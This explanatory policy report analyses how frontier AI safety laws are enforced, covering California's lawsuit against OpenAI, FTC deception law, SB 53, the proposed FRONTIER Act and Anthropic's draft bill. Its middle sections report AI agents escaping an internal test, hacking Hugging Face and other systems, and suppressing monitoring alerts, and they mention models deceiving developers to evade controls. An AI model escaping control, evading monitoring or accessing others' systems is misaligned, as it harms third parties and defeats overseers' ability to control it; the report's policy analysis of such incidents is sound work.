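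If Larkfield had never trained or begun training a model above the threshold, it would not be a frontier developer, and even California's special whistleblower protections would not apply. The EU's systemic-risk rules would still apply, because their threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Below that, a provider would generally have only the EU's basic duties for general-purpose models, such as documentation and a summary of training data. Those duties begin at 10^23 operations for models that can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

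Whether a model is covered can depend on how the company counts its operations. The state laws include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. If Larkfield spends 7 × 10^25 operations on a model's original training and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. If Larkfield instead uses a much larger model to write training material for a new, smaller one, it could argue that only the smaller model's own training counts, because the laws do not mention the computing power that went into the larger model. Kaplan's statement does not settle how many Claude models the laws cover unless Anthropic counted operations the way the laws do.

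Better training methods will make a fixed threshold less useful each year. If methods become three times as efficient annually, the rate Anthropic uses as an example of normal progress, a developer could match a 10^26 model after three years with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold. Developers have mostly used such gains to build stronger models, so the largest training runs may stay above the threshold while smaller but highly capable models fall below it.

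Outsiders cannot easily tell which models California's law covers. A transparency report must include a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it need not state the number of operations used to train the model. If a company releases a model without a report, the public may not know whether the company broke the law or the model was under the training threshold.

The California Legislature wrote in 2025 that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. A computing threshold does well on the first point because developers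 plan their training runs in advance, but poorly on the second if only the developer knows how much computing it used. The department can only advise, so the threshold will remain 10^26 operations until legislators change it.

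## How have the authorities used their powers so far?

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI in the first state lawsuit over cyberattacks by AI models. The suit relied on consumer protection and public nuisance law, both far older than Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the state's frontier AI law. Florida and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have also used consumer protection law. Authorities can use such laws against a company that says one thing about safety and does another, but the laws seldom stop a company from openly lowering its standards.

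### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. Around the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

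The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its testing. The company had given assurances that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Yet in the weeks before the attack, the state says, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which would resemble a breach of a safety framework.

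IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the state's two legal claims. The first, under California's Unfair Competition Law, covers the allegedly misleading statements and the agents' access to other people's systems. That law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second claim is public nuisance, meaning conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. For this claim, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

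Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to develop and test its models safely, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The comparison with other labs might help OpenAI against the nuisance claim if the company can show that its precautions were normal for the industry. It does not rebut the deception claim, because a false statement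 about OpenAI's own testing would be misleading however other labs ran theirs.

The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively. The company did tell the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

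Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. Bonta cites the 80 incidents and the company's October report that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. In September OpenAI had promised to disclose incidents even when their significance was uncertain. Lawyers at other companies may now advise against making the same promise.

Bonta also had political reasons to hesitate. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

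### Why California used older laws

The complaint's first page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because a breach of almost any other law can count as an "unlawful" business practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But IBTimes UK's account of the unfair competition claim mentions only misleading statements and unauthorised access.

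SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the case. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, three of the four kinds require physical harm to have already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody can therefore fall outside all four. The institute adds that public data do not show whether the model mainly responsible for the July attack was above SB 53's computing threshold.

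Bonta could have alleged that OpenAI broke its legal framework, but that framework leaves out most of the specific duties in OpenAI's voluntary one. SB 53's ban on false statements is also limited to statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. Under the Unfair Competition Law, however, the state can use anything OpenAI told the public about its testing, including blog posts.

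The older laws also offer a better remedy. SB 53 provides only a fine when a company violates its own framework, whereas Bonta wants a judge to use the older laws to change how OpenAI tests its models.

Fines under the older law could be small or very large, depending on how courts count violations. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than half of SB 53's $1 million maximum for one violation. But courts can find far more violations by counting misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

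The nuisance claim does not depend on a promise. Even if OpenAI had deleted its framework before the July test, the state could still argue that the test endangered the public. But a judge would have to decide how much risk is too much without an agreed technical standard. Such cases can also be slow. One that Californian cities and counties brought against lead paint makers began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement.

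Another advantage of the Unfair Competition Law is that private organisations can sometimes sue under it, whereas only the Attorney General can sue over a breach of a framework under SB 53. Four days before Bonta sued, four non-profits used the law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

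Bonta also negotiated safety commitments from OpenAI when it restructured in October 2025. He said the concessions would ensure the company prioritised safety (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). He had leverage because OpenAI began as a charity and his office oversees charitable assets. He does not have that leverage over most developers, which are ordinary companies.

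### Florida, the FTC and other authorities

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The state accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* reports that the suit makes ten claims. Four allege deceptive and unfair trade practices, one alleges public nuisance, and the others allege negligence, defective products and fraud.

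In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office asks the court for an injunction to stop these practices in the state, an end to the alleged nuisance, and a ban on OpenAI collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The case concerns harm to people who use a chatbot, so it will probably not settle whether a developer must keep its promises about catastrophic risk. But it could show how far a judge will go in ordering a developer to change a model. Reuters reports that a bipartisan group of eight states filed suits over similar harms in October.

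Other states have asked OpenAI about the July attack but have not sued over it. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a joint demand by several attorneys general. New York and Illinois cannot yet enforce their frontier AI laws because the duties in those laws do not begin before 1 January 2027.

The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, began investigating AI developers in the summer. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding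 Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A subpoena does not mean the agency has found a violation.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. But the Institute for Law & AI found that OpenAI had not reported a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The company has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

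Uncertainty about the law may explain some of this. The AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", but legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems. For example, the definition covers serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission interprets the duty to include serious cybersecurity breaches, but its interpretation does not bind the courts. The Act also applies mainly to models on the European market, and the main model in the July attack was internal. A model that OpenAI released that month was also involved, which gave the company a clearer reason to report.

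EU officials may share some of this information with their American counterparts, so Bonta could in principle learn from the EU what he says OpenAI will not tell him. The AI Office prefers to start with private talks, so it may also be pressing OpenAI for changes without the public knowing.

### How deception law reaches a safety framework

Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a company deceives consumers if it says or omits something likely to mislead a reasonable person about a matter that affects their choices. California's test is similar, and the state's Attorney General does not have to prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

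Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier, says on its website that staff watch its most dangerous tests at all hours, but nobody is on duty at weekends. A hospital chooses Larkfield's model over Marwick's partly because of this claim. Larkfield has probably deceived the hospital, even if no model ever escapes. To prove this, a prosecutor needs Larkfield's statement, its staff rota and some evidence that customers care about supervision, but doesn't have to show that a model crossed a capability threshold.

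Deception law also makes the split between legal and voluntary documents matter less. If Anthropic or OpenAI claimed to follow its voluntary policy but did not, it could still be deceiving customers.

A deception case also denies the company the final say over what its promise means. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI defended itself by explaining what it had meant by an ambiguous passage. In a deception case, the court would give much more weight to how a reasonable reader understood the words than to what OpenAI privately intended.

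But the statement must be reasonably definite. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making its Roadmap goals less ambitious merely because it cannot meet them, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that it had not tried. Many frameworks are also technical documents that few customers read, so a company could argue that a particular promise did not affect anyone's decision to buy.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception under its general powers. But it can obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order. If an AI developer accepted such an order, it could no longer amend its safety promise alone.

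### What Gateway Learning shows about amendments

The FTC has also acted against companies that changed their promises. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, told customers it would not rent out their personal information without consent. In 2003 it began renting the information to marketers anyway. It then rewrote its privacy policy to permit this and continued to rent out information it had collected under the old policy.

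In its 2004 case, the FTC alleged that Gateway had deceived customers by breaking its original promise. It also called the retroactive use of the new policy unfair and accused the company of failing to give the promised notice of changes. Gateway settled, gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals, and agreed not to apply material changes to old data without customers' express consent.

The table applies the FTC's reasoning to Larkfield.

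| Larkfield's conduct | Closest part of the Gateway case | Strength of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a model without the security it promised, then softens the promise | Renting out data before changing the policy | Strong |
| Softens its framework without the public notice it promised | Failing to give promised notice of changes | Strong |
| Sells a model with a promise to keep a safety filter, then removes the filter | Applying the new policy to old data | Plausible |
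| Openly softens its framework, then releases a new model | None | Weak |

The last row matters most for frontier AI, and the analogy fails there. Gateway's customers had already handed over their information, relying on the old promise. When Larkfield releases a new model under a new framework, its customers can read the current terms before they buy. They may be disappointed, but Larkfield has not taken anything from them under the old terms.

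The remedy does not transfer well either. Gateway could ask each customer for permission to use their data. Larkfield's customers could agree to a weaker filter against biological weapons, but most of the people such a weapon might kill are not its customers, and nobody can get consent from each of them.

The FTC could instead argue that the weakening itself is unfair. It would have to show that the change causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that people cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. Bystanders cannot avoid a pandemic. But the agency would struggle to show that one amendment made such a disaster likely, and Larkfield would cite the medical research its model supports as a benefit. Gateway also settled, so no court tested the FTC's theory in that case.

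This precedent does little to restrain a company that amends its framework openly, as Anthropic's withdrawal of its unconditional promise to pause shows. Some supporters say they relied on the promise, but mostly in deciding whether to trust or support the company, not whether to buy its product. A deception case would be stronger if evidence showed that Anthropic had broken the promise before withdrawing it, or had never intended to keep it.

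### How California is implementing SB 53

Deception cases usually begin after something has gone wrong. SB 53 was supposed to give officials earlier warning, and it divides the work among several agencies.

| California body | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Investigates and sues over violations | Receives no routine audit of whether developers follow their frameworks |
| Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks | SB 53 does not let it demand a technical investigation |
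| Department of Technology | Recommends each year whether to update the law's definitions | Can only advise |
| Government Operations Agency | Recommends amendments to existing law under a recent executive order, including a broader definition of reportable incidents | Legislators must adopt them |

From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also publish an annual report on incidents. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the report will contain only anonymised and aggregated data. The public may therefore learn how many incidents developers reported, but not whether a particular company kept its promises.

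The fullest study of this work is the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators choose stricter rules. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they hold much of the expertise, and public bodies then check what the companies say. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues regard the law as a first step and think early decisions about which companies it covers, how detailed frameworks must be and which incident reports to examine first will shape the system for years.

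So far California is better equipped to trust AI companies than to verify what they tell it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call for a stronger system of testing and assessment, and for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that automates AI research. OpenAI's response to the subpoena, if Bonta describes it accurately, supports their call for better information about incidents, because officials knew which company to ask and had the legal power to do so, but say they still could not get a full account.

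The Institute for Law & AI proposes more specific changes. Developers would have to report a model that escapes its controls or carries out a cyberattack, whether or not anyone is hurt. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the current computing threshold. Developers would also have to report near misses. The Office of Emergency Services could compel records and testimony, work with outside experts to examine the systems involved, and publish its findings.

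More reporting could make companies less candid if every report became evidence in a lawsuit. The institute suggests that Europe consider a "safe harbour" like the one in aviation, which shields people from sanctions when they report incidents. A complete exemption would be too generous to a company that had lied about its safeguards. California could instead protect companies from sanctions for reporting and still be able to punish the deception.

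The state would also need qualified people to use any new powers, and it has to compete for such people with the companies it oversees. Since working on the Carnegie study, one of its authors has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

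## How would the proposed federal laws be enforced?

California can sue a developer that breaks its safety framework but has few ways to find out whether one has. The most complete federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would make the largest developers hire government-licensed inspectors to judge whether their precautions are good enough. It would also let the Commerce Department stop a model that threatened an imminent catastrophe. For dangers short of that, officials could learn that a framework was inadequate and still have no clear power to make the developer fix it.

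Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. Anthropic has since circulated a rival draft in Congress, and Trahan has been rewriting her own bill since the November elections.

### Who the bill covers

The bill would place developers in three tiers. Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A "large" developer would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly compliance audit. A "very large" developer would also undergo regular adequacy assessments.

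A developer counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for a very large developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. The lower tier would cover a developer that has raised billions from investors but sells little, which California's test of $500 million in yearly revenue would exclude.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the rules, license the inspectors and receive the reports. The bill provides no budget for this work, and developers' registration fees would cover only the cost of the register. Congress could still fund the office through its annual spending bills. By contrast, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have given $300 million over three years to CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models,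 according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. This limit is odd because better training methods keep making smaller models more capable, and Anthropic has trained some of its leading models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### From enactment to the first assessment

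The table shows the latest date for each step, assuming the bill becomes law on 1 January 2027 and Commerce licenses its first inspector nine months later.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | Commerce issues minimum requirements for frameworks, licensing rules for inspectors, and criteria for deciding which changes to a framework are material |
| 1 October 2027 (assumed) | Commerce licenses the first inspector |
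| 1 January 2028 | Large developers publish frameworks, register and hire compliance auditors |
| 1 October 2028 | Very large developers hire a licensed inspector |
| 1 April 2029 | Commerce receives the first adequacy reports, with more at least every six months |

The 27-month wait could grow because the bill sets no deadline for Commerce to license any organisation. If no suitable organisation applied, the adequacy assessments would never begin.

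The bill calls the inspectors independent verification organisations. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would check that developers had fixed problems. A licensed verifier could demand unredacted records and interviews, and would also examine models that a company uses only internally.

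The developer would choose its own verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. The bill counters this by requiring Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. The verifier could keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. Victims of a catastrophe would have little recourse against a careless verifier, since they could sue only over death or serious injury that it caused by wilful misconduct.

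### What counts as adequate

Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier, followed its framework perfectly while its filter missed a misspelled pathogen. A compliance auditor would pass that conduct, but a verifier would have to judge whether the filter was good enough. Larkfield could still amend its framework and publish a justification within 30 days, as under the state laws, but the verifier would hold the new version to the same standard.

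Under that standard, a developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. Suppose Larkfield's model brings $20 billion in benefits a year and carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people. If the verifier values each life at $10 million, the accident would cost $100 billion, which makes the expected cost $100 million, and the model passes easily. If the same accident could kill 10 million people, the expected cost is $100 billion and the model fails.

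The test also has a weakness when a model is very useful. In the first case, suppose a $1 million filter would halve the risk, saving an expected $50 million. Larkfield could meet the bill's definition without the filter, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. Commerce could perhaps correct this by including cheap, effective safeguards in its minimum requirements for frameworks, whatever the overall balance of benefits and risk.

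### Following one bad report

Suppose the verifier finds on 1 March that Larkfield's biological filter is inadequate and recommends a better one. The verifier sends its report to Larkfield and the Under Secretary at the same time. Larkfield has 14 days, until 15 March, to describe what it has done or intends to do in response. The verifier then has seven days, until 22 March, to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March, Larkfield must send Commerce a report that includes the opinion, and publish a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the verifier's report.

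Suppose Larkfield replies on 15 March that it intends to do nothing. The verifier writes that this is inadequate, and Larkfield forwards the opinion to Commerce on time, so it has met every deadline. The bill would fine Larkfield for failing to hire a verifier, withholding records, missing a report or lying in one, but it lists no penalty for leaving the filter as it is. The verifier may refer violations to the Attorney General, but Larkfield would not clearly have committed one.

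Government lawyers could point to two phrases that suggest a stronger duty. One passage applies the bill's "corrective action obligations" to internal models, which implies that developers have such obligations. Another instructs the Under Secretary to make rules on circumstances "mandating corrective action or loss of license". But that instruction appears among the rules for verifiers, and the penalties apply to breaches of listed duties, which do not include making the recommended repairs.

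If the danger were not imminent, Commerce could still press Larkfield in several ways. It could order another assessment at any time and seek a fine if Larkfield refused. The published report might alarm customers. If Larkfield promised a better filter in its framework but didn't install it, the Attorney General could sue for breach of the framework and ask a court to order compliance.

Commerce could also tighten the minimum requirements for every developer's framework, which would take months of public consultation. Even then, it is unclear whether developers could be penalised for violating those requirements. The bill penalises violations of the section on frameworks, which lists nine topics a framework must cover but does not mention the Under Secretary's requirements. The sponsors evidently meant those requirements to be binding, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep.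 Lori Trahan's office describes frameworks as "conforming to" them. Adding one sentence to the bill would resolve this, and another could make it an offence to ignore a verifier's recommendation without an adequate alternative.

### Stopping a model in an emergency

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and could also act without a verifier's report.

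| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Provisional order takes effect | When Commerce serves it on the developer |
| Developer asks for a hearing | Within 10 days |
| Commerce rules on the request | Within 30 days of receiving it |
| Provisional order lapses | After 45 days at most |
| Final order lapses | After 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |
| Developer appeals against a court's judgment | Within 30 days |

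The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and let it fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger were too imminent. At the hearing, Commerce would have to show the developer its evidence and prove that the order was justified, though the Secretary or a deputy the Secretary chose would decide the case. A federal court in Washington could review a final order and set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Before a final order, courts could suspend a provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

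These powers are strong, but the bill would give companies more protection than Anthropic had in June, when Commerce forced its models off the market by letter. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) objected that the government had improvised with legally doubtful authority and given the company no due process. Under the bill, each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Commerce would have to publish final orders.

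The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might still send a letter like June's if it gave a different reason, such as the theft of American technology. Officials could therefore have fewer procedural duties when they act on a less urgent danger.

Much would depend on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, a model that could help a terrorist at some unknown date poses a present risk, so Commerce could stop Larkfield's model over its weak filter. A court might decide that Congress must have meant something more by "imminent", particularly since the bill provides a separate, gentler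 process for ordinary inadequacy.

### Penalties and the state attorneys general

Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. California's law has no such rule. If Larkfield skipped a test that its framework required and left the breach uncorrected for 90 days, the maximum federal penalty would be $90 million. In an earlier example, waiting for an outside laboratory would have cost Larkfield $50 million in sales. If Larkfield were certain to pay the maximum penalty for skipping the test, the fine would exceed the value of those sales after 50 days.

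Defying an emergency order would bring fines of up to $10 million a day. When early release was worth $200 million to Larkfield, fines at the maximum rate would have matched the gain in 20 days. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could also go to prison for up to ten years, a penalty that executives cannot pass on to shareholders.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports that developers and verifiers send to Commerce. They could then sue for the same daily penalties and for a court order, although only the Secretary could issue an emergency order. States could therefore still enforce the law if a president who dislikes AI regulation appointed a U.S. Attorney General who never sued.

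Federal enforcement would take priority over state enforcement. Once the US Attorney General sued, states could not bring their own cases over the same violations, and any case a state had already started would stop. The state could resume its case if the federal one ended without a binding decision on the merits. A settlement might count as such a decision, so the federal government could take over a strong state case and settle it on weak terms.

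### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic had been showing its own draft bill to members of Congress when Politico published it on 16 October. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to test for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would regularly review each company and its models.

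Anthropic's leaked bill differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in its rules for evaluators and the power to stop a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that evaluators would register with Commerce but could certify themselves. To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge that a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent, and no other agency could suspend one. The thresholds for casualties and damage would be the same as in California's law, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

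Safety advocates were furious. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that evaluators without licences would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Suppose one evaluator charges Larkfield $5 million for three months of testing and another charges $500,000 for two weeks. Larkfield would save money and time by choosing the second, and the first would soon have to offer something similar. Licensing would not remove this pressure, because Larkfield would still choose and pay its verifier, but Commerce could refuse to license an organisation that planned to do only two weeks' work.

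Shakeel Hashim objected in the newsletter Transformer that the draft would make a dangerous model much harder to block. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

Requiring Commerce to petition a court is easier to defend than relying on self-certified evaluators. After June, Anthropic has an obvious reason to want the Commerce Department to need a judge's approval, and federal judges can issue temporary orders within days or hours. If Larkfield earns $10 billion a year from one model, a mistaken 45-day order would cost it about $1.2 billion in revenue, slightly more than the $1 billion at which both bills count damage as catastrophic. But if the danger is a pandemic, delay could do more harm than a mistaken order, and under Anthropic's draft the model would stay available while Commerce made its case to a judge. A compromise might let Commerce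 stop a model immediately and require it to justify the order in court within a week.

The draft also looked narrower than Anthropic's position in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for four dangers, including automated AI research. The draft's grounds for blocking a model do not include automated AI research. Anthropic called the wording of the clause displacing state laws "not precise enough" and told lawmakers it would revise it. The promised revision did not address the main complaints about evaluators and the court petition.

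### Amodei's principles and ARI's conditions

In November Amodei published what he called an early outline for legislation, with five principles. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. He also wants speed limits that would stop short of full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, and some control over the pace of frontier development as a whole.

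The FRONTIER Act already includes versions of the first two principles, and verifiers' access to staff and systems partly meets the third. The Act contains no speed limit, though one could be easier to enforce than a test of adequacy. If the law made developers wait 60 days before using a new model to improve the next, as Amodei has recommended, an inspector could check compliance by comparing two dates in the company's records. The main difficulty would be defining "using", since engineers might ask the new model to fix a small bug on its first day.

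Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had accused the leading developers of retreating from their promises, set a more demanding standard. It listed six conditions it considers the minimum for any federal law and promised a detailed proposal based on them. The table compares the conditions with the FRONTIER Act as introduced and with Anthropic's leaked draft.

| ARI's condition | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
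|---|---|---|
| Developers do not set the standards alone | Met: Commerce sets minimum requirements for frameworks | Doubtful: no standards for evaluators |
| Government sets and enforces compulsory standards | Partly met: daily fines, but none for inadequacy itself | Partly met: compulsory duties, but evaluators certify themselves |
| Models pass a substantive evaluation before release | Not met: developers publish results but need not pass | Not met: developers test, but Commerce must go to court to block a release |
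| Clear rules for restricting a model | Met for imminent catastrophes only | Met for imminent catastrophes only, through a court |
| Independent assurance, which government supplies at first | Partly met: licensed private verifiers from the start | Largely unmet: registered private evaluators |
| Narrow displacement of state law, and only by a strong federal law | Partly met: three subjects, but no such condition | Partly met: the same three subjects, with wording under revision |

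ARI wants the government to provide the first assessments because a market of independent private assessors does not yet exist. That would avoid the FRONTIER Act's open-ended wait for a first licence, but Commerce would need money and expert staff that the bill does not provide. ARI also wants officials to be able to restrict a model when its developer violates clear standards, even if no catastrophe is near, which would help with Larkfield's filter.

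### What would happen to state laws

The most contested clause in the FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override, state law. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary lists the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. A court would have to decide whether California's duties, which were already in force, are "new".

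The clause has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish their first federal frameworks. If the clause displaced California's law immediately, Larkfield could spend that year with no legal duty in the United States to publish or follow a framework. A simple fix would be to leave state laws in place until their federal replacements are ready. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, wanted this change, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

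The second gap in incident reporting is that the clause would block state reporting rules for any AI model, while the federal duty would cover only frontier models. California therefore could not adopt LawAI's proposal to make developers report escapes by smaller models, and federal law would not require those reports either. For frontier models, the federal duty would be stronger than California's, because developers would have to report any loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt.

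States would keep some powers. The bill preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, so California could continue its consumer protection and nuisance case against OpenAI. California's whistleblower protections probably also fall outside the three areas, which matters because the FRONTIER Act contains none.

The clause is narrower than the one in the June draft, which would have placed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two industry associations among that draft's supporters and the union federation AFL-CIO among its critics. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a letter against the freeze from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states, 98 of them Republicans according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over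 federal AI regulation plan* (2026). After the sponsors narrowed the clause, the consumer group Public Knowledge went from opposing the draft to backing the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

Supporters of preemption want a single national standard. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, both sponsors argue that such a standard would protect the public without slowing innovation. The technology trade group CCIA estimates that it would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), that estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general,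 so it is poor evidence for displacing three frontier safety laws that share most of their wording.

### The bill after the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that changes the preemption clause so that it would override only state laws that protect the public less than the federal law does. States could keep stronger laws.

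A floor would prevent Congress from weakening existing protections, but it would give companies much less of the uniformity they want. A developer that meets a strict federal rule usually also meets a weaker state rule, so displacing the state rule spares it little besides paperwork. Courts might also have to decide which law is more protective. New York allows fines of $3 million for repeated violations, while the FRONTIER Act would allow fines of $1 million but count every day separately. The full text of the act might settle how to compare them, but Trahan has not released it.

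*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The bill would then lose its Republican author while moving further from the light national standard the White House wants.

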